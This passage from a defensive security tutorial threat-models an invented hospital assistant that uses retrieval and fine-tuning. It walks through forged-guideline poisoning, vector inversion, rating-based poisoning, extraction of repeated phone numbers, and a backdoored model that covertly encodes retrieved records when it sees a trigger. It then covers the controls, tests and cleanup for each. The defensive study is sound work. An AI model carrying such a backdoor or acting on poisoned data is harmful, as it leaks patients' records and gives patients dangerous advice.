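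Two other defences in the benchmark have similar gaps. A classifier that rejects suspicious questions blocked most attacks that openly asked for copies, but it did not block the IKEA attack. Instructing the model to summarise reduced word-for-word copying. In a Vietnamese medical collection, the copying score for random words fell from 100 to 4. But a summary can still contain a patient's name and diagnosis.

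### Limits, sanitised passages and synthetic corpora

A daily limit on each account's questions slows down someone who is copying the corpus. At 50 questions a day and ten chunks per question, one account needs at least 96 days to retrieve all 48,000 chunks. Ten stolen accounts could do it in about ten days, so the hospital should also look for groups of accounts that are retrieving different parts of the corpus. The limit doesn't protect Mrs Hale, because one question may be enough to retrieve her information.

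Sanitising passages protects individual records better. Software can remove names, dates and addresses before a passage reaches the model. Removing them before the passage enters the corpus is safer because it also keeps them out of the index and the logs. But some combinations of ordinary facts can still identify a person, and doctors may need the details that were removed. VAGUE-Gate, which rewords the sensitive parts of retrieved passages, gave only moderate protection in Qi and colleagues' tests because it left most of the surrounding text unchanged.

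The hospital can also replace the whole corpus with a synthetic one. SAGE does this by having a language model rewrite every document, so the system never searches the originals. Qi and colleagues compared four defences for limiting what answers reveal. SAGE was the strongest, but the average similarity between the answers and the retrieved text was still 53 out of 100. They estimated that rewriting 112,000 medical conversations would cost about $217 and take more than ten days. That delay is a problem if the dose limits change every week.

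Rewriting alone does not guarantee privacy, since a faithful version of the pharmacist's memo still describes the patient's reaction. According to Xu and colleagues, DP-SynRAG creates a synthetic corpus with differential privacy, which limits what any number of questions can reveal. But differential privacy also limits how much the corpus can depend on any single document. If only one of the hospital's memos contains the new dose limit, a strict guarantee may remove it along with the patient's details. This approach suits a corpus of many similar cases better than one where a single document can change the right answer.

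### Why the permission check must come first

Suppose a receptionist is allowed to read the visiting rules but not the pharmacists' memos. The receptionist asks the assistant whether Mrs Hale has ever reacted badly to a drug.

If the system checks permissions only after the model has answered, the model has already received the memo. It might reply that it can't discuss Mrs Hale's reaction, which confirms that she had one. It might also reword the memo enough that a filter doesn't recognise it. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes a deliberate version of this leak, in which an attacker supplies a language model that contains a backdoor. When a question contains the trigger, the model encodes the retrieved documents in its output, so a filter that checks for similar wording would probably miss them.

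If the check runs first, the memo never enters the prompt, so neither a clever question nor a backdoored model can get it out.

The permission check should be part of the search itself. If the system picks the top five passages and then removes the forbidden ones, a receptionist may get an empty answer even though a permitted passage ranked sixth. The empty answer would also suggest that the corpus contains something hidden. Every passage in the index therefore needs a copy of its document's permissions, which must be updated whenever the document's permissions change. The software must also take the user's identity from the login, because anyone can type that they are a doctor.

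None of this affects text that the model has already learned. If the supplier fine-tuned the model on the memo, the model might still describe Mrs Hale's reaction from memory when the receptionist asks the same question, even if the search correctly returns nothing about her. The weights don't record which document each fact came from, and all users share the same weights.

The hospital therefore has to apply permissions before training as well. It can leave the memos out of the training set and let the assistant find them only by searching. If it trains on them, it should let only staff who may read all of the memos use that model.

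## What does a finished threat model look like for one system?

The example in this section is invented, including its staff, figures and test results. The hospital sets up a second assistant, which drafts replies to messages that patients send through its website. For each message, the software searches a corpus of 300 treatment guidelines and a vector index of that patient's clinic notes. A language model then writes a draft, which a nurse corrects and sends. An outside supplier fine-tuned the model on 20,000 past messages and their replies. Nurses can also question the model in a chat window and rate its answers. Every three months, the supplier repeats the fine-tuning with the latest replies and the answers that nurses liked.

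A hosting company runs the index, which holds only vectors, chunk numbers and a code for each patient. The text of the notes stays at the hospital.

*Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a real counterpart to the guideline corpus, a RAG system that searches about 300 documents from NICE, which publishes clinical guidelines in the UK. A hospital can replace those documents with its own without changing the software. But different people would write them, so the hospital couldn't reuse a threat model written for the national version.

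### Tiers and dependencies

| Asset | Secrecy | Integrity | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment guidelines | Low | High | Anyone may read them, but a wrong dose can reach a patient |
| Index of clinic notes | High | Medium | The vectors encode diagnoses; a nurse with the patient's record open would probably notice a wrong note |
| Fine-tuning set | High | High | It contains patients' messages, and bad examples can affect drafts until the supplier retrains |

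The assets depend on one another as follows:

- Guidelines → guideline vectors → prompt → draft
- Clinic notes → note vectors → prompt → draft
- Messages, replies and ratings → fine-tuning set → model → draft
- Draft → nurse's reply → clinic notes and the next fine-tuning set

The last line means that the assistant's output feeds back into two of its own assets. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that someone who controls retrieved text can contribute to the prompt. In this system, the same person can also influence the draft and, through the nurse's reply, contribute to the next fine-tuning set. A doctor who edits guidelines can therefore contribute to the training data without having been given access to it.

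### The completed records

| Field | Treatment guidelines | Index of clinic notes | Fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Low secrecy, high integrity; at worst, a fatal dose | High secrecy, medium integrity; at worst, 9,000 patients' diagnoses for sale | High secrecy, high integrity; at worst, leaked messages or months of unsafe advice |
| Owner | Dr Okafor, chief pharmacist | Ms Lind, head of records | Dr Rao, clinical safety lead |
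| Copies | Vectors, keyword index, cached drafts, backups | Two backups at the host, one test copy | Supplier's copy, three older versions, the model |
| Writers | 40 doctors, three pharmacists, a program that collects national updates | The indexing program and everyone who writes notes | Patients, 60 nurses, and everyone who can write a guideline |
| Readers | All staff; patients through replies | The host's engineers; nurses, for one patient at a time | The supplier's engineers; anyone who sees the model's answers |
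| Suppliers | National guideline body, assumed honest | Hosting company and embedding provider | Fine-tuning supplier and maker of the original model |
| Attackers | Thief with a doctor's password: contribute | Dishonest engineer at the host: inspect | Hostile nurse: contribute; curious user: indirectly inspect |
| Routes | Forged update; inversion excluded because the text is public | Theft and inversion | Poisoned ratings, extraction, membership inference |
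| Evidence | Laboratory attacks on other RAG systems | Laboratory inversion, mostly of short texts | Laboratory attacks, mostly on small models |
| Controls | Second pharmacist's approval, dose check, nurse's review | No names in the vectors, encrypted backups | Contact details removed, limit on ratings per nurse |
| Tests | Pharmacists stopped 17 of 20 forgeries; the dose check stopped two of the other three | 500 inverted vectors gave four names and 90 diagnoses | Testers recovered none of 300 planted phone numbers |
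| Remaining risk | Harmful advice that contains no dose; medical director accepts | Patients identifiable from several notes; not accepted, index to move in-house | New extraction methods; medical director accepts |
| Review events | New writer or source, automatic sending | New host, embedding model or chunk size | New data source, new model, change to ratings |

### A forged guideline

The attack on the guidelines goes like this:

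1. A thief obtains a doctor's password with a fake login page.
2. The thief saves an "updated" guideline for a blood thinner, with the daily dose doubled.
3. The software indexes the file overnight.
4. A patient asks how many tablets to take. The search returns the forged guideline, and the draft repeats its figure.
5. The nurse has 50 drafts to check and sends this one. The patient takes the dose and starts to bleed.

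The hospital's main control comes before step 3. The software holds every new or changed guideline until a pharmacist who didn't write it approves it. An attacker with two stolen accounts could still submit a forged guideline and approve it, and a tired pharmacist could approve a forgery that looks right.

The second control is a program that compares each dose in the draft with the hospital's formulary, a list of approved drugs and their dose limits, and blocks any dose above the limit. This would stop the doubled dose, but not a forged guideline that tells patients to keep taking the drug before surgery, because that advice contains no dose. The formulary also becomes a high-integrity asset and needs its own record, since anyone who can edit it can disable the check.

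The nurse's review is the weakest of the three. If nearly all the drafts are correct, nurses will learn to skim them.

### A stolen index

An engineer at the hosting company copies a backup of the index. They train an inversion model for the embedding model that produced the index and run it on the stolen vectors. Most of the reconstructions are incomplete, but some contain a name and a diagnosis. The engineer blackmails those patients.

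The assistant already knows which patient is writing and can find the notes by the patient's code, so the search doesn't need names. The hospital therefore removes names before embedding. If half of the 40,000 chunks contain a name and the software catches 98% of these, 400 chunks will still have one. The thief can also combine chunks that share a code. One note may mention a patient's village, another the patient's job and a third a rare disease, which together could identify the patient.

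The hospital also encrypts the backups with a key that the host doesn't have. This stops the engineer in this example, but not an engineer who can query the running database. Moving the index to the hospital's own computers would remove the host's engineers from the list of readers and add the hospital's administrators, whom the hospital can at least supervise.

### Poisoned ratings

A nurse who wants to corrupt the model doesn't need direct access to the fine-tuning set. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then approves the answer only when it is false. After training on these ratings, the model is more likely to choose the false statement when someone asks an ordinary question.

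With 200 poisoned examples in a training set of 2,000, a 7-billion-parameter model chose false claims about made-up subjects in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. When the model answered in its own words, the same number of poisoned examples had no effect on such claims, and 5,000 out of 10,000 poisoned only 16% of answers. The attack was better at making the model favour a kind of insecure code, which appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions with 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a model's existing behaviour than to overturn its knowledge.

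The hospital's assistant writes free text, so a few hundred ratings probably wouldn't train it to give a false dose. It may be easier to train it to tell patients with chest pain to wait and see, which could be fatal, because it already correctly gives that advice for many minor complaints.

The hospital uses at most 20 ratings per nurse in each round of training. A fixed limit is safer than a percentage, since 100 poisoned examples still had a strong effect among 10,000 ordinary ones in a multiple-choice test about financial news. The supplier discards any rated answer that already appears in the nurse's prompt, because the published attack works by putting the answer there. Several nurses could still work together, and an attacker could find a prompt that produces the false answer without stating it.

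### Phone numbers that patients repeat

The fine-tuning set can also leak. Patients with long illnesses write many times and often sign with a phone number, so the model may see the same number in dozens of messages. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured the effect of this repetition. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each repeated one to 50 times, and then prompted the model with the text that came before each one.

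The results differed greatly between models. When a detail appeared ten times, Gemma 2 2B revealed it in 88% of cases and Llama 3.2 1B in 64%. Gemma 3 1B revealed almost nothing at ten repetitions, but it revealed the detail in 62% of cases at 50. A hospital can't assume that a repetition count that was safe for one model will be safe for the next.

Differentially private training with ε = 5 stopped every extraction attempt in the main test, at all levels of repetition. But accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47% for Llama and from 87% to 74% for Gemma 2. For a detail that appears in 50 examples, the formal guarantee weakens to ε = 250, which is no protection, so the result at 50 repetitions is only an experimental finding. Clipping each example's effect without adding noise was unreliable. It delayed the leak in Llama, but in Gemma 3 it raised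 extraction at 50 repetitions from 62% to 83%.

The hospital replaces phone numbers, addresses and names with placeholders before training, which reduces accuracy much less. The software will miss some details, and the messages still describe symptoms.

Membership inference is less of a concern here because the messages come from every clinic.

### How one forged guideline spreads

Suppose the forged guideline gets past the pharmacist and contains harmful advice without a dose, so the dose check doesn't catch it. Each week, 30 patients ask about the drug. The forgery changes half of the drafts, and nurses miss the error in a fifth of those. That makes three wrong replies a week, or 39 over a 13-week quarter.

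The software saves each reply in the patient's clinic notes and indexes it. If a pharmacist later deletes the forged guideline, the assistant can still retrieve the bad advice from the patient's notes. The supplier then trains the model on the 39 replies, and the model may start giving the advice to other patients without retrieving it.

The hospital's limits on individual contributors don't help, because the replies come from many honest nurses. A signature on each reply would only confirm that a nurse sent it. The hospital therefore records which guidelines the assistant retrieved for each reply, and the supplier leaves out replies based on a guideline less than 90 days old. This gives staff time to find a forged guideline, but it fails if nobody notices the forgery within 90 days. The model also learns genuine changes later, but this matters little because the assistant can retrieve the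 new guideline.

### Testing the records

**Planted records.** Testers switch off the software that removes contact details and add 300 invented patient messages with invented phone numbers to a copy of the fine-tuning set. They plant another 60 numbers ten times each. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) removes one ordinary example for every planted one to keep the dataset the same size. It also keeps only planted texts whose endings have a perplexity between 28 and 110, because the model could guess a more predictable ending by luck, and a much less predictable one wouldn't resemble a patient's message. After training, the testers give the model the text before each phone number and count how many numbers it completes.

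**Membership audit.** Testers also write 300 similar messages that they keep out of training, and check how well the strongest known attacks separate the two groups. This can't replace the extraction test, because a record can be easy to recognise as training data and still be hard to extract. When Noor and colleagues used membership scores to predict which planted details a model would reveal, a score based on loss had an AUC of 0.69 and the window-based attack had 0.54, barely better than guessing.

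**Controlled poisoning.** In a copy of the system that no patient can reach, testers add forged guidelines and ask about each one in several wordings. They record separately whether the search returned the forgery, whether the draft repeated it and whether a control caught it. The forgeries should be subtle. In an example from *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the attacker changes "No acute cardiopulmonary process" in a patient's report to "Mild cardiopulmonary process noted" and adds equally mild findings about the heart, lungs and bones. To see how often a forgery would get into the corpus, testers can also send 20 forgeries through the real approval process, as long as they withdraw any approved ones before the nightly indexing.

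**Inversion.** Testers take 500 vectors from the hospital's own index, run an inversion attack and count the names, drugs and diagnoses it recovers. They then pair each note with the wrong vector and count again. If the attack "recovers" diabetes from 5% of the wrong vectors, that much of the original result may be guesswork.

### What 300 failures prove

The testers recovered none of the 300 phone numbers planted once. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that all n fail is

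(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher success rate would make 300 failures even less likely. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. To find the limit exactly, they set the formula equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

A single success would have raised the limit to about 1.6%. For the 60 numbers planted ten times each, zero successes would show only that the rate is below about 5%.

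Many tests contain fewer independent trials than they seem to. Noor and colleagues report no successes in 9,600 checks of privately trained models, which would put the rate below 0.03% by this formula. But they checked the same 800 details in each of 12 trained models, and only 80 of those details appeared 50 times. Counting each of those 80 once gives an upper limit of about 4% for this group, which is the most exposed. They warn that finding no extraction doesn't prove extraction is impossible.

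The 1% limit applies only to the method the testers used, which was to give the model the exact text before each number. It doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker, who can learn from each failure and might find a prompt that works every time. The 300 failed attempts provide no evidence about other methods. Even at 1% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

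The record should therefore name the attack, the number of independent trials and the date, instead of stating that extraction is "below 1%".

### Scores that look more exact than they are

Managers often want a number for each risk so that they can decide what to fix first. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, calculate one from 0 to 10 for each attack:

score = 10 × likelihood × impact

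For a digital attack, likelihood is the attack's feasibility multiplied by its success rate in published research. The feasibility and impact figures come from a questionnaire that the system's owner fills in for one type of attacker at a time.

The published success rates are a weak point. In the studies of PoisonedRAG described earlier, a single forged document succeeded between 30% and 69% of the time. With a feasibility of 0.8 and an impact of 0.9, the score could therefore be anywhere from 2.2 to 5.0, yet FRAME reports scores to three decimal places, such as 5.984. A language model collected the success rates from research papers, and when the researchers checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8. More than half of the papers were about computer vision. If FRAME has no results for a system like the hospital's, it uses results from less similar ones.

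FRAME also rescales feasibility so that the easiest attack on a system gets 1 and the hardest gets 0. An attack can therefore score 1 merely because the others are harder, so comparing feasibility scores between systems is risky.

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real systems. The people who worked on each system said whether they agreed with the top five risks, and three experts gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. They all saw FRAME's answers first, which makes agreement more likely. A stronger test would have asked the experts for their own rankings beforehand.

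*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) proposes estimating losses in money. A team would estimate how often each kind of incident happens and what it costs, then simulate many possible years. If losses exceed £2 million in 5% of the simulated years, the team might keep £2 million in reserve. The paper describes this method but doesn't run a simulation.

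Its evidence on frequency comes from 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025. All fitted into the taxonomy's nine categories, but 124 fell into three (misuse, unreliable outputs and supply chain), leaving nine for the other six, which include poisoning and privacy. The database also doesn't count the systems that had no incident, so a hospital can't turn these figures into a yearly probability. If the hospital guesses that a £5 million poisoning incident has a 0.1% yearly chance, its expected annual loss is £5,000, but a guess of 2% raises that to £100,000, and simulating 10,000 years won't show which guess is right.

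*PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems because it doesn't score risks. For each flow of data in a system, a language model lists possible privacy threats, using passages retrieved from two collections on the subject. The researchers tried it on face-recognition and self-driving systems. They had no expert list of correct answers, so they measured how often two language models agreed.

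Agreement between the two models is weak evidence of accuracy, since both had the same reference collections and could make the same mistakes. The researchers also treated two threat names as the same if they shared more than a fifth of their words, so "inversion attack" and "poisoning attack" could count as a match. The paper reports agreement to four decimal places, but one figure doesn't match the paper's formula. For face recognition, doubling the observed agreement of 0.7818 and subtracting 1 gives 0.5636, not the reported 0.5782.

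A completeness score can mislead in a similar way. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025) gives a threat model 0.93 out of 1 because six of its seven system assets were fully present in a real language model. The score shows that the asset list fits that language model, but not that the threat model includes 93% of the threats.

The hospital's team can use FRAME's questionnaire and PriMod4AI's lists to look for attacks it has missed. It sets priorities using the tiers and records the range of published results. A forged guideline comes first because it could kill someone, and it would stay first at any plausible success rate.

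### Cleaning up after a forged guideline

A nurse notices that a draft contradicts what she learned in training and reports it. The hospital blocks the doctor's stolen account and stops the assistant from answering questions about the drug. Staff then need to find the source of the draft's advice.

They start with the log of retrieved passages. If the log is incomplete, they can use RAGOrigin, which Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, designed for systems whose models they can't inspect. It needs only the question, the wrong answer and access to the corpus:

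1. It sorts the passages by similarity to the question and divides them into groups.
2. It has the model answer from one group at a time, and stops once enough groups produce a different answer from the reported one.
3. It scores each passage in the groups it has checked by its similarity to the question, its relevance and its influence on the wrong answer.
4. It separates the high-scoring passages from the rest.

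The researchers tested RAGOrigin against 15 attacks and report high accuracy, including on a corpus of 16.7 million texts, but they assumed that users report errors honestly. An attacker could report a correct answer as wrong to get a genuine guideline deleted, so a pharmacist should read each suspect passage before anyone removes it.

The attacker may have planted more than one forgery. RAGForensics, from *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), searches repeatedly until no poisoned text remains among the top results. If the attacker changed one sentence in a long, genuine guideline, deleting the whole document would also remove good advice. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a system that uses the logged question, answer and passages to try to find the exact characters responsible.

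The staff then follow the dependencies from the guideline to everything derived from it:

| What the forgery reached | What staff do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline folder | Keep one locked copy as evidence and delete the rest | The collection program may fetch the file again |
| Chunks, vectors and keyword index | Delete them and rebuild both indexes | The database may only hide deleted vectors |
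| Cached drafts | Empty the cache | A nurse may have an old draft open |
| Backups | Mark the affected dates | Someone may restore one in an emergency |
| Sent replies | Contact every patient who received one | Some patients may already have followed the advice |
| Clinic notes | Add a correction and re-index the note | The search may return the error without the correction |
| Fine-tuning set | Remove every reply that used the forgery | The log may have missed some |
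| Model | Return to the last version trained before the forgery | That version lacks later improvements |

Contacting patients comes before any of the technical work.

### Why the model may need retraining

The supplier might offer to make the model "unlearn" the bad replies instead of retraining it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of unlearning, reports that existing methods often fail to remove behaviour caused by poisoned data, even when the developer knows exactly which examples were poisoned. Results on image classifiers vary. In *MUBox* (2025), two methods kept a model accurate after an attack with mislabelled images but did not remove the poison's effect.

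Retraining also fails if some of the poison stays in the data. *Potion* (2024), also a study of image classifiers, describes how undiscovered poisoned examples put the backdoor back into the new model. If the forgery led to 39 wrong replies and the log links only 30 of them to it, the supplier would train the new model on the other nine. Nine may be too few to matter, but nobody has established a safe number for this kind of error. The supplier should therefore also search the training set for replies that give similar advice about the drug, whether or not the log links them to the forgery.

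After retraining, testers ask the model about the drug with search switched off, so that its answers show what it has learned rather than what it can look up. They should word the questions in many ways. The limits of the 300-trial calculation apply here too.

### Changes that reopen a record

Each change to the system should prompt the team to review particular records:

| Change | Records to reopen | Reason |
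|---|---|---|
| The software starts collecting guidelines from another website | Guidelines, fine-tuning set | Strangers may be able to contribute to both |
| The assistant sends simple replies without a nurse | All three | The last human check disappears |
| The hospital changes its embedding model or chunk size | Index | The old inversion test no longer applies |
| A contractor receives a copy of the index | Index | Another group can inspect the vectors |
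| Patients can rate replies | Fine-tuning set | Thousands of people can now contribute ratings |
| The supplier changes the original model | Fine-tuning set | The new model may reveal details after fewer repetitions |
| Researchers publish an attack that needs less access | Any record that excluded the attack | The reason for excluding it may no longer hold |
| Staff find a forgery or a leak | The affected record and everything derived from that asset | At least one control failed |

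The hospital also reviews all three records once a year, because some changes are too gradual to trigger a review. Nurses who corrected a third of the drafts in the first month may correct very few a year later, either because the drafts have improved or because the nurses have stopped reading them closely.
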